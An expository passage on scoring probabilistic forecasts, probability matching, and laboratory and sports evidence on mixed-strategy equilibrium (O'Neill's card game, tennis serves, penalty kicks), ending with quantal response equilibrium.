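Hit rates can't grade a forecast that names no single outcome. A scoring rule can, because it computes a number from the reported probabilities and the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster reports g and outcome k occurs, the two most common scores are

Brier score = (1 − gₖ)² + Σ gⱼ², where the sum runs over the outcomes that did not occur,

logarithmic penalty = −ln gₖ.

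Lower is better for both. (Some authors reverse the signs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses the lower-is-better convention.) The Brier score runs from 0, for a forecast that was certain and right, to 2, for one that was certain and wrong. The equilibrium distribution scores 0.31 if bottom-left occurs and 1.24 if top-right does. If the equilibrium is right, the expected scores are:

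| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium distribution | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Probability 1/4 on each outcome | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Bottom-left, stated as certain | 0.93 | infinite |
| A draw, stated as certain | 1.24 | infinite |

Bottom-left occurs more than half the time, but a forecaster who calls it certain scores worse than one who knows nothing and gives each outcome probability 1/4. The expected logarithmic penalty for the certain forecast is infinite because it assigns probability zero to outcomes that may occur.

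The draw's expected Brier score is exactly twice that of the distribution. A draw stated as certain scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. It is wrong with probability 1 − Σpⱼ², so its expected score is 2(1 − Σpⱼ²). The distribution scores 1 − 2pₖ + Σpⱼ² when outcome k occurs, and averaging over k with probabilities pₖ gives 1 − Σpⱼ².

Publishing a random draw as a certainty, instead of the distribution, worsens the expected Brier score by the same amount whether or not the equilibrium is right. If outcome k occurs, the draw scores 2(1 − pₖ) on average, which is 1 − Σpⱼ² more than the distribution scores. This difference is the same for every k, and in this game it is 0.62.

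Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. Both scores above have this property. If the true distribution is r, the expected Brier score of a report g is

Σ(gₖ − rₖ)² + 1 − Σrₖ².

The forecaster controls only the first sum, which is zero when g = r and positive otherwise. For the logarithmic penalty, the avoidable part is Σ rₖ ln(rₖ/gₖ), which is also zero only when g = r.

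Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One credits the forecaster with gₖ, the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. This is also the hit rate of a draw from g, so the proof above applies, and the forecaster does best by putting probability 1 on the most likely outcome. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers who study behavior in games often use this score in the form of an error rate. In their example, 6 of 10 people defect. A model that predicts 60 percent defection has an error rate of 0.48, while one that predicts universal defection has an error rate of 0.40. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects a simple count of correct predictions for a similar reason. It compares models by the likelihood of the data, which ranks them in the same order as the logarithmic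 penalty.

Even proper scores can be hard to interpret. The model that predicts 60 percent defection gets a Brier score of 0.48 on data it fits perfectly. If 9 of 10 people defect in a second experiment, its prediction is off by 30 percentage points, yet its score improves to 0.36 because less varied data are easier to predict. For reporting results, d'Eon and colleagues recommend the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies. This is 0 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and on any one set of data it ranks models in the same order as the Brier score.

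They also warn that the logarithmic penalty scores many equilibrium predictions as equally bad. An equilibrium often gives some actions probability zero, and if even one person chooses such an action, the penalty is infinite, however good the rest of the forecast was. Some researchers avoid this by adding a small probability to every action, but then they are testing a different model with an extra parameter.

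### Probability matching

People often predict each outcome about as often as it occurs, though they would do better to always predict the most likely one. Psychologists call this probability matching. *Lawful Uncertainty* (Yudkowsky 2008) discusses an experiment in which subjects guess the colours of cards that come up in random order, 70 percent of them blue and 30 percent red. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²) for someone who guesses blue at random 70 percent of the time. Even subjects who earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials predicted the more common event only 76 percent of the time. With 70 percent blue cards, that gives about 604 correct guesses, compared with 700 for always guessing blue.

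Yudkowsky comments that "a random key does not open a random lock". The best sequence of guesses, all blue, doesn't resemble a typical sequence of cards, and he suspects that the all-blue strategy doesn't occur to most people.

*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes an experiment that supports that suspicion. Subjects saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red, and guessed which cup in each pair hid a coin. The experimenters had chosen the cup by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red. Many subjects guessed green seven times and red three times. But when the experimenters then described this strategy and the strategy of guessing green every time, over 40 percent of these subjects said that always guessing green would earn more. Subjects who compared the two strategies before playing were less likely to split their guesses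 seven to three.

Koehler and James think that people who match start with the question "how many of each will there be?", to which seven green and three red is a good answer, and then use that answer to predict each individual outcome. A forecaster who predicts a single game by drawing from an equilibrium distribution is likewise using an answer about overall frequencies to predict one outcome.

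Training in statistics or game theory doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. In an investment experiment reported in *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021), subjects who had taken probability and statistics classes randomized more than others. In *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems* (2002), Rubinstein asked students in a game theory course where they would wait for a friend who would enter a mall by one of four gates, with probabilities of 21, 27, 32 and 20 percent. About 69 percent chose the likeliest gate, but 28 percent chose to draw a gate at random with those probabilities, which lowers the chance of meeting from 32 to 26 percent. The students had no money at stake, but the card guessers who earned nickels did no better.

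### Players and forecasters

Rubinstein gave another class the same four percentages in a story about a police officer, who has to say how often a roulette wheel should send the only available policeman to each gate to arrest a suspect. This time only 33 percent of the students always sent the policeman to the most likely gate. The question encouraged randomizing, but Rubinstein also thinks it plausible that the students imagined a suspect trying to avoid the policeman, in which case randomizing makes sense.

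A player may need to be unpredictable in a way that a forecaster usually doesn't. If the row player in the test game always chose bottom, a column player who noticed would always choose left, and the row player would get 0 instead of the equilibrium average of 2/3. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky accepts that against an opponent one should sample from a distribution that game theory determines. But a forecaster who writes "bottom-left" in a sealed envelope every time loses nothing by being predictable, because the players can't react to the forecast.

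Nash's argument about predictions known to the players applies if they read the forecast before they choose. Forecasting any single outcome of this game, whether the most likely one or a random draw, gives one of the players a reason to act against the forecast, but forecasting the equilibrium distribution gives neither player such a reason.

Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) showed in *Of matchers and maximizers* that probability matching can be optimal under competition. Suppose 15 forecasters each name one outcome of the test game, and those who are right split a prize equally. If all 15 name bottom-left, each expects 8/225 of the prize, and one who switched to bottom-right would expect 4/15. If 8 name bottom-left, 4 bottom-right, 2 top-left and 1 top-right, each expects 1/15 and none can gain by switching. These forecasters match the probabilities to get a larger share of the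 prize, which lowers their average hit rate.

### When a draw is the right tool

Random draws are useful when a task calls for realistic variation, such as simulating the row player's earnings over 150 plays. The row player earns an average of 2/3 per play, or 100 in total, and the total usually falls between about 80 and 120. A simulation that draws each outcome from the distribution reproduces both the average and the spread. If it used the likeliest outcome every time, the row player would earn 0 in every play.

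Forecasts of frequencies also need the whole distribution. Over 150 plays, the expected counts are 20 for top-left, 10 for top-right, 80 for bottom-left and 40 for bottom-right. A forecaster can calculate these by multiplication, without random draws. Draws help with questions that have no convenient formula, such as how likely the row player is to earn nothing six plays in a row.

A random draw is also useful as input to a later random step. For example, a model of prices might require a set of firms that have entered a market before it adds random changes in demand. Using only the most likely set of entrants would leave out much of the uncertainty.

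When there are several possible equilibria, the simulation should draw an equilibrium first and then draw both players' actions from it. Drawing each player's action separately from their overall probabilities would lose the correlation between the two actions. If the same pair plays every evening and keeps to one equilibrium, the simulation should draw an equilibrium once and use it for every evening.

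One draw is rarely enough. If a forecaster publishes the frequencies from N independent draws and the equilibrium is right, the expected Brier score is

(1 + 1/N)(1 − Σpⱼ²).

With N = 1 this is the doubling derived above. The expected quadratic penalty is 10 percent higher with ten draws than with the exact distribution, and 1 percent higher with a hundred. The logarithmic penalty is more severe, because an outcome that never came up in the draws gets a frequency of zero, and the penalty is infinite if that outcome occurs. In the test game, top-right has a 25 percent chance of never appearing in twenty draws.

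Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since they often run a model several times to get a set of possible outcomes, called an ensemble. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) points out that an ensemble is not itself a distribution, so someone has to decide how to turn it into one. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the uncorrected version of a widely used score rewards overconfidence when the ensemble is small, and that "fair" scores correct for this. The Brier score has the same bias when applied to raw frequencies. With a single draw (N = 1), the best policy is to report the most likely outcome every time instead of drawing at random.

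A forecaster who uses random draws should make many of them and record the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so that others can reproduce them. The forecaster should choose the seed before seeing any results, to avoid trying seeds until one gives a convenient outcome. The exact distribution, which is only four probabilities in a two-by-two game, should appear alongside the draws because readers need it to score the forecast or to decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters.

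### What a few observations can show

One observed outcome is weak evidence for or against a mixed prediction. Even top-right, the rarest outcome in the test game, has a probability of 6.7 percent, so no single result could reject the equilibrium at the usual 5 percent level. If we start out undecided between the equilibrium and a rival theory that gives each outcome a probability of 1/4, seeing bottom-left raises the equilibrium's probability from 50 to 68 percent, and seeing top-right lowers it to 21 percent.

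If the forecaster published only a draw, checking whether it came true is an even weaker test, because the draw misses 62 percent of the time even when the equilibrium is exactly right. A pure equilibrium is much easier to contradict, because one different outcome is enough.

To see how much data a real test needs, take only the prediction that the row player chooses top with probability p₀ = 1/5. Suppose the true probability is p₁, and we want a test that wrongly rejects a correct prediction 5 percent of the time and detects the error 80 percent of the time. The standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

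n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

| True probability of top | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17 |
| 40% | 36 |
| 30% | 137 |
| 25% | 528 |

Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data. With ten observations, the test rejects the prediction if the row player chooses top six or more times. If the true probability is 30 percent, the test rejects about 5 percent of the time, so passing it with ten plays is almost no evidence for the equilibrium.

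The observations also have to be independent, and repeated choices by the same person often aren't. If a fifth of the population always chooses top and everyone else always chooses bottom, watching one person 137 times gives the same information as watching them once, so we would need 137 different people.

### Wolpert's distribution over strategies

In predictive game theory, Wolpert proposes reporting a probability distribution over all the pairs of mixed strategies that the players might use, rather than a single equilibrium. In a two-by-two game, each pair is a point (p, q) in a square. Equilibrium theory picks out one or more of these points, but doesn't determine how likely each one is, and gives the rest of the square zero probability. Wolpert instead spreads probability over the square.

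The mixed strategies describe any randomness in the players' choices, and the distribution over the square describes the forecaster's uncertainty about which strategies they are using. The probability of an outcome is its average probability over all the strategy pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is. A forecaster who needs a single prediction combines the distribution with a loss function, which measures how bad each possible error would be. Wolpert and Bono (2014), in *Distribution-valued Solution Concepts*, argue that this solves the problem of choosing among equilibria, because it normally leaves one best prediction. That prediction depends on the forecaster's loss function as well as on the game.

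Wolpert uses Bayes' rule to set the weights. Each player has a rationality number that determines how far their expected payoff falls short of the best available. The starting weights favour strategies with high entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A pair with entropy S gets a weight proportional to exp(αS), where α is a positive number that the forecaster chooses.

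In Wolpert's example of a coordination game, these weights imply that two rational players will settle on the worse option more often than the better one, which few people would expect. The players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both are fully rational, three equilibria remain: both choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3. The two pure equilibria have zero entropy and so get equal weight, although one gives each player twice as much as the other. The mixed equilibrium gets more weight than either for every positive α. With α = 1, it has a probability of about 64 percent, and the forecast gives both players choosing B a probability of 46 percent and both choosing A only 25 percent. Wolpert's own formula counts the entropy of only one player, which makes the mixed equilibrium less likely but still leaves B ahead.

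Wolpert presents the entropy weights only as a reasonable starting point, and the proposal doesn't depend on them. A forecaster could instead estimate weights from past play, as Bajari and colleagues did for highway contractors. Whatever the weights, a forecaster who puts weight on several equilibria has to predict both players' actions together. In the earlier forecast for Bach or Stravinsky, with weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent, each player is more likely to choose their own favourite, but the chance that both do is only 9 percent.

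## Tests of mixed equilibrium in the laboratory and in sport

When two people play the same game many times, a mixed equilibrium makes three claims about their choices:

- each player uses each action with its equilibrium frequency;
- all the actions that a player uses earn the same average payoff;
- each choice is independent of what happened in earlier rounds.

People can satisfy one prediction of mixed equilibrium and violate another. Someone who alternates between heads and tails in matching pennies shows heads exactly half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern can then win every round. Checking whether a player's actions earn equal payoffs tests the opponent's mixing, because the payoffs are equal only if the opponent mixes correctly. This test is useful in sport because researchers can count how often each action succeeds but often can't observe enough to compute the equilibrium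 frequencies.

### O'Neill's card game

Early laboratory experiments gave mixed equilibrium little support, but many assumed that subjects' utility was proportional to the money they won. In 1987, Barry O'Neill published a game that avoids this assumption. Each round has only two outcomes, a win or a loss, so anyone who prefers winning has the same equilibrium strategy, whatever their attitude to risk.

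Each player has an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show one card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and player 2 wins otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player shows the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got a nickel.

The average frequencies came close to the equilibrium prediction of 40 percent jokers. Based on the counts in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001), people in player 1's position showed the joker 36 percent of the time and those in player 2's position 43 percent. With 2,625 choices in each position, chance alone would rarely move the average more than two points from 40 percent, so the theory is not exactly right, but many forecasters would be pleased with errors of this size.

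Individuals varied much more, with joker frequencies from 16 to 72 percent. Fourteen of the 50 players were outside the range from 30 to 50 percent, whereas we would expect only about two if everyone had mixed at 40 percent. The player 2 who showed the joker 72 percent of the time was easy to beat, since player 1 wins whenever both show jokers. The opposing player 1 won 29 of the 35 rounds in which he or she showed a joker, but only 15 of the 70 in which he or she showed a number card. Showing the joker every time would have won 76 rounds instead of 44, if player 2's choices had stayed the same.

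Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the experiment and found less support for equilibrium than O'Neill had. Players' choices depended on their own earlier choices, and several players also responded to their opponents' past moves. Play did not get closer to equilibrium with experience. Brown and Rosenthal conclude that the players didn't believe their opponents were following the equilibrium. This is plausible, but a player who did believe it could also have responded to past moves without lowering their expected payoff.

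Walker and Wooders tested the other two claims on the same data. At the 5 percent level, they rejected equal win rates between jokers and number cards for 10 of the 50 players, when chance alone would produce two or three. To test independence, they counted runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs. One player showed 52 jokers and 53 number cards in 79 runs, whereas a random order would give about 53 runs. The test rejected independence for 15 players, and 13 of them switched too often.

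Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*, report experimental support for the theory in two-person zero-sum games. With enough data, a statistical test can reject an equilibrium prediction that is off by only a few percentage points, so a forecaster can't judge from a rejection alone whether the prediction was close enough to be useful.

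### Changing a player's own payoffs

When both players mix in a two-by-two game, changing one player's payoffs should change only the *other* player's probabilities. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested this with three versions of matching pennies that subjects played once. The payoffs are in cents, and only X changes:

| | Left | Right |
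|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The row player should choose top half the time in every version, and the column player should choose left with probability 40/X. Here is what they did:

| X | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

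The equilibrium predicted choices well when the payoffs were symmetric. In the other two versions, it was roughly right about the column players but badly wrong about the row players, nearly all of whom chose according to their own payoffs. In the game with X = 320, the equilibrium probability of top and right is 44 percent, but multiplying the observed frequencies gives 81 percent.

The row players chose sensibly. With 16 percent of column players choosing left, top earned 85 cents on average and bottom 74. Both would have earned 75 cents if a few more column players had chosen right, as the equilibrium requires, so the column players' small error was enough to make top the better choice for every row player.

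In *Games with Unique, Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Ochs (1995) had subjects play similar games repeatedly, which should favour the theory more than single play because subjects can adjust. Row players still chose the action with the raised payoff more than half the time. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents?*, cite two later studies that found similar results in games that are not zero-sum. Selten and Chmura later used twelve games with mixed equilibria to compare Nash equilibrium with rival models.

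### Playing against an equilibrium opponent

Shachat and Swarthout wanted to know whether people adopt their part of an equilibrium when the opponent is already playing the other part. Sixty students each played 200 rounds of one game. They played the first 23 against another student. Without telling them, the experimenters then replaced each student's opponent with a computer that drew its choices from the equilibrium mix. Half the students played this zero-sum game, in which both players should choose left with probability 2/3:

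| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Against the computer, left earns the row player an average of 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 of a token per round, and right earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Over the remaining 177 rounds, the row player can expect 118 tokens, worth $11.80, from any strategy, including choosing left every time, alternating, or following a rule based on past rounds. The column player's expected loss is also the same whatever the column player does.

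As in any mixed equilibrium, the student had no incentive to mix in the equilibrium proportions. A human opponent might have noticed and exploited a mistake, but the computer never changed its strategy.

In the last 100 rounds, 20 of the 30 students who played this game chose left with a frequency significantly different from the equilibrium frequency of 2/3. The choices of half of the 30 were consistent with choosing each action half the time.

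The other 30 students played a game in which each player chooses between a gamble, which pays 2 tokens or nothing, and a safe action, which always pays 1. Against the computer, both actions average 1 token. In equilibrium, each player gambles half the time, but 16 students gambled significantly less often. Gambling less makes sense for anyone who dislikes risk, and such a person's utilities would differ from the token payoffs the experimenters used to compute the equilibrium.

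Across both games, the runs test rejected independence for 26 of the 60 students. Of these, 22 switched actions too rarely, unlike O'Neill's players. In a later experiment, reported in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy play*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014) told subjects that they were playing a computer, but not what strategy it used. They then estimated a model in which each person has a current strategy, such as always choosing left or mixing evenly, and occasionally changes to another. People mixed evenly more often than they used the equilibrium mix, and they seldom switched between mixing and sticking to one action. This may explain why the students had too few runs, since someone who chooses left for a long stretch and then right for a long stretch produces few runs.

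*What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2009) reports an experiment in which 21 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker played against a computer. The computer followed the equilibrium for 15 rounds, then increasingly tried to predict and beat each player's next move, which gave the players a reason to mix correctly. They played O'Neill's game and a version of the zero-sum game above, switching positions halfway so that equilibrium play would win half the rounds.

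The poker players still didn't follow the equilibrium, but they lost little by it. They won 48.5 percent of the payoffs in O'Neill's game and 49.6 percent in the other. Another 13 played against a computer that chose every action equally often. By always choosing a best response, they could have won 62.5 percent in O'Neill's game. They won 57.5 percent, so they partly exploited the computer's mistake.

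### Tennis serves

Professional athletes have more practice than laboratory subjects and much more at stake. In tennis, a server can aim at either side of the service court, and the receiver has to guess which side to cover. Walker and Wooders illustrate this with a game whose entries are the server's chances of eventually winning the point:

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
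| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the server serves left with probability 8/15, the receiver guesses left with probability 2/3, and the server wins 65 percent of points in either direction. In a real match, we see the direction of the serve and who wins the point, but not the receiver's guess or the four probabilities. We can therefore use tennis matches to test for equal payoffs and independence, but not to test whether players use the equilibrium frequencies.

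Walker and Wooders recorded the first serves in ten important men's tennis matches. They split each match into four games, one for each combination of server and side of the court, because players' strengths differ between sides. Over the 3,026 serves that went left or right, servers won 64 percent of points after serving left and 65 percent after serving right. Tests of each game rejected equal win rates at the 5 percent level in only one of the 40 games, while chance alone would produce two rejections on average. But the players switched direction more often than they would have if each choice were independent of the last, and a joint test rejected independence with a p-value of 0.001.

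Equal win rates are weaker evidence of equilibrium play than they seem, because a receiver's mistakes change them only slightly. If receivers in the example guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds, servers would win 68.5 percent of points going left and 61 percent going right. Walker and Wooders' joint test would detect this mistake in 58 percent of samples the size of theirs. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) reports simulations in which receivers guess left 60 percent of the time, and the same test detects that mistake in only 8.5 percent of samples.

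Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches that an electronic ball-tracking system recorded between 2005 and 2009. They showed that the older tests reject equality too often when there are many matches with few serves each, and developed a test without this problem. With a sample as large as theirs for men, the new test would have an 85 percent chance of detecting the error if every receiver guessed left 65 percent of the time instead of 66.7 percent.

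| First serves | Win rate, serving left | Win rate, serving right |
|---|---|---|
| Men, right side of the court | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Men, left side of the court | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Women, right side of the court | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Women, left side of the court | 56.6% | 56.0% |

The new test uses random numbers, so its result can vary on the same data, and Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times. It rejected equal win rates at the 5 percent level in only one run for men's first serves, but in 45 percent of runs for women's first serves. When they divided the women's matches by the receiver's ranking, equality held against receivers in the top half but clearly failed against the rest.

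They suggest that men face stronger selection. Men serve faster, so a man who guesses badly loses more points and may never reach the courts that used the system. A woman with the same weakness can make up for it later in the rally. The data don't test this explanation directly.

Both men and women switched direction too often. The average correlation between one first serve and the next was −0.09 for men and −0.15 for women. Part of this negative correlation is a statistical artefact, since random sequences of 30 serves have an average correlation of about −0.03. The runs test allows for this and still rejects independence for both men and women. Higher-ranked men had less predictable serves, but ranking made no difference among women.

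### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in soccer is closer to a single play of a game. The goalkeeper has to commit to a side at about the same time as the kicker, and researchers can see both choices. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 kicks. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data: Professional Sports and Mixed Strategies*, give rounded scoring rates from that study, with all kicks reduced to two directions:

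| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 58% | 95% |
| **Kick right** | 93% | 70% |

Let q be the probability that the goalkeeper goes left. The kicker is indifferent when

0.58q + 0.95(1 − q) = 0.93q + 0.70(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.25/0.60 = 0.417. If the kicker kicks left with probability p, the goalkeeper is indifferent when

0.58p + 0.93(1 − p) = 0.95p + 0.70(1 − p),

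which gives p = 0.23/0.60 = 0.383. The predictions are very close to the frequencies that Palacios-Huerta observed:

| | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker kicks left | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Goalkeeper goes left | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Given how often goalkeepers chose each side, the matrix implies that kicks to the left score 79.3 percent of the time and kicks to the right 79.7 percent. Palacios-Huerta also tested individual players who had taken part in at least 30 penalty kicks. The tests rejected equal scoring rates at the 5 percent level for only two of the 22 kickers, and the players' choices were independent over time, unlike those of the tennis players.

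Palacios-Huerta reports that these tests have substantial power, but a test of a single kicker has little. If a kicker takes 12 kicks to the left and 18 to the right and scores on about 80 percent overall, the two scoring rates must differ by about 29 percentage points before the usual test rejects equality. Even if goalkeepers always went right, the rates in the matrix would differ by only 25 points, so the test would fail to detect this extreme mistake more than half the time.

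Each kicker also faces many goalkeepers, and combining the data from different goalkeepers can make correct play look wrong. Suppose a kicker scores 90 percent of the time in either direction against a weak goalkeeper and 70 percent in either direction against a strong one. The kicker faces them equally often, and kicks left 70 percent of the time against the weak one and 30 percent against the strong one. In the combined data, kicks to the left score 84 percent of the time and kicks to the right 76 percent. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* describes a field experiment in which the same soccer players faced each other repeatedly. Most players' behavior was consistent with the theory, but treating different opponents as identical led to false rejections of it.

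Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002), in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, dealt with this problem by working out which predictions still hold when kicks by different players are combined. They studied all 459 penalty kicks in the top French and Italian leagues over three years, treating left, centre and right as separate choices. As predicted, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there. Tests of individual kickers rejected equal scoring rates at the 10 percent level for 5 of the 27 with at least five kicks, compared with about three expected by chance, although five kicks provide very little evidence about one person's strategy.

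### Professionals in the laboratory

Professionals who learn to mix well on the field might also do so in an unfamiliar game. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had Spanish professional soccer players play O'Neill's game and a two-by-two game based on penalty kicks. In O'Neill's game, the players chose the four cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the equilibrium frequencies of 40, 20, 20 and 20. Individual players also came close to these frequencies, and few made choices that showed any dependence on earlier rounds.

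Levitt and colleagues could not reproduce this. They tested students, bridge players, poker players and 32 professional soccer players from three American teams. In the zero-sum game that Shachat and Swarthout also used, players in equilibrium choose the more common action 67 percent of the time, but students chose it 61 percent of the time and poker players 56 percent. More than half of the individuals in each group differed significantly from the equilibrium.

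In O'Neill's game, the averages were again within a few points of equilibrium for every group, but between 20 and 45 percent of individuals differed significantly from it. The American soccer players' averages were further from equilibrium than those of the students or the poker players. Levitt and colleagues asked 12 of the soccer players whether the game reminded them of any other, and none mentioned penalty kicks. The researchers conclude that the professionals probably have the skill but don't apply it in an unfamiliar setting.

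The two experiments differed in several ways, any of which might explain the results. The American players played 75 rounds in each position instead of 200 in one, sat in their own locker rooms and faced teammates. Many professional soccer players also rarely take penalties.

Other evidence casts doubt on the Spanish data themselves. Levitt and colleagues calculate that averages so close to equilibrium would occur only about one time in ten even if every player mixed perfectly. Wooders (2010) found in *Does Experience Teach?* that professionals who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. This brought their overall frequencies closer to equilibrium than independent choices usually would. By this test, the students in the same experiment played closer to equilibrium than the professionals did.

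### When average frequencies come close

A forecaster with no theory could give every action the same probability. This table compares that forecast with the equilibrium:

| Choice | Equal probabilities | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joker, player 1 in O'Neill's experiment | 25% | 40% | 36% |
| Joker, player 2 in O'Neill's experiment | 25% | 40% | 43% |
| Kicker kicks left | 50% | 38% | 40% |
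| Goalkeeper goes left | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Column player chooses left, X = 320 | 50% | 12.5% | 16% |
| More common action, students | 50% | 67% | 61% |
| More common action, poker players | 50% | 67% | 56% |
| Row player chooses top, X = 320 | 50% | 50% | 96% |

The equilibrium predicts choices best in O'Neill's game and in penalty kicks, where every win or goal is worth the same to the player and the frequencies combine many people's choices. In these games, players aren't drawn towards one action by large differences in their own payoffs. The column players in Goeree and Holt's experiment were in a similar position, because their two actions offered equally large prizes. They could also easily see that 320 cents would tempt the row player.

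The equilibrium prediction was least accurate for the row players in the same game, who faced that temptation themselves and played only once. Ochs found a similar effect in repeated play, so repetition alone doesn't remove it. Experience doesn't guarantee equilibrium play either, since the poker players' average was closer to equal probabilities than to the equilibrium, even though mixing is part of their job.

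An equilibrium that matches average frequencies may still fail to predict a particular person's next choice. In O'Neill's experiment, a forecast of 40 percent jokers was reasonable for the group but would have been far too low for the player who showed the joker 72 percent of the time. Knowing a player's previous choice can improve the forecast, but whether it makes a switch or a repeat more likely depends on the setting. Tennis players change direction on the next serve more often than the equilibrium implies, while many of the students who faced Shachat and Swarthout's computer repeated their last action more often.

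## Models that predict choices better than Nash equilibrium

When Goeree and Holt raised the row player's prize for the outcome top and left to 320 cents, 96 percent of row players chose top, although the equilibrium probability of top stayed at one half. In a Nash equilibrium, players never choose an action that pays even a cent less on average than another. People make small mistakes more often than large ones, and models that allow for this usually predict laboratory choices better.

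### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the best-known of these models in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). Players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the usual version, called logit, the row player chooses row i with probability

pᵢ = exp(λuᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of row i against the column player's actual mix. The column player chooses in the same way. A quantal response equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies that satisfies both players' formulas at once, so each player's expectations allow for the other's mistakes.

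The number λ measures the players' precision. If λ is zero, they choose every action equally often, and as λ grows, their choices approach a Nash equilibrium. With two actions, only the difference in expected payoff matters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × difference)).

If λ is 0.05 for each cent of payoff, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one 73 percent of the time when it pays 20 cents more, and 98 percent of the time when it pays 80 cents more.

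In Goeree and Holt's game with the 320-cent prize, let p be the probability of top and q the probability of left. Top earns 320q − 40 cents more than bottom, and left earns 40 − 80p cents more than right. With λ = 0.05, the two equations are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 16q)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(4p − 2)).

We can solve the two equations by trial and error. If we guess that p is 0.80, the second equation gives q = 0.23, and the first then gives p = 0.85, which is higher than the guess. If we guess that p is 0.84, the second equation gives q = 0.20, and the first then gives p = 0.78, which is lower than the guess. The guess and the result agree at p = 0.82 and q = 0.22. There is only one solution, because a higher guess always leads to a lower result.

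The same method gives the predictions for the other versions of the game:

| | Nash | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, prize of 80 cents | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Left, prize of 80 cents | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Top, prize of 320 cents | 50% | 82% | 62% | 96% |
| Left, prize of 320 cents | 12.5% | 22% | 13% | 16% |
| Top, prize of 44 cents | 50% | 36% | 39% | 8% |
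| Left, prize of 44 cents | 91% | 64% | 86% | 80% |

The model reproduces the effect of a player's own payoffs. When the prize for top rises, the column player has to choose left less often to offset the increase. But column players respond gradually, so they choose left less often only if top has become noticeably more common.

Unlike Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so an estimate of λ from a game played for cents can't be applied to a game played for dollars without a further assumption.

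In a game with several Nash equilibria, there may also be several quantal response equilibria when λ is large. One way to choose among them is to start at λ = 0, where there is only one, and follow it as λ increases. In the stag hunt, this path leads to both players hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, the path that is symmetric between the players leads to the mixed equilibrium, so this method doesn't predict which concert two people would agree on.

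### How much the model can fit

By the early 2000s, researchers had fitted quantal response equilibrium to auctions, bargaining and many other games, often very closely. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a close fit may not be evidence for the model. The logit formula comes from adding a random error to each action's payoff and assuming the player chooses the action with the highest total. The errors may represent miscalculations or, as in Harsanyi's model, private reasons for preferring an action. If researchers can choose the distribution of the errors freely, the model can match any choice frequencies in any game, as long as every action has a positive probability.

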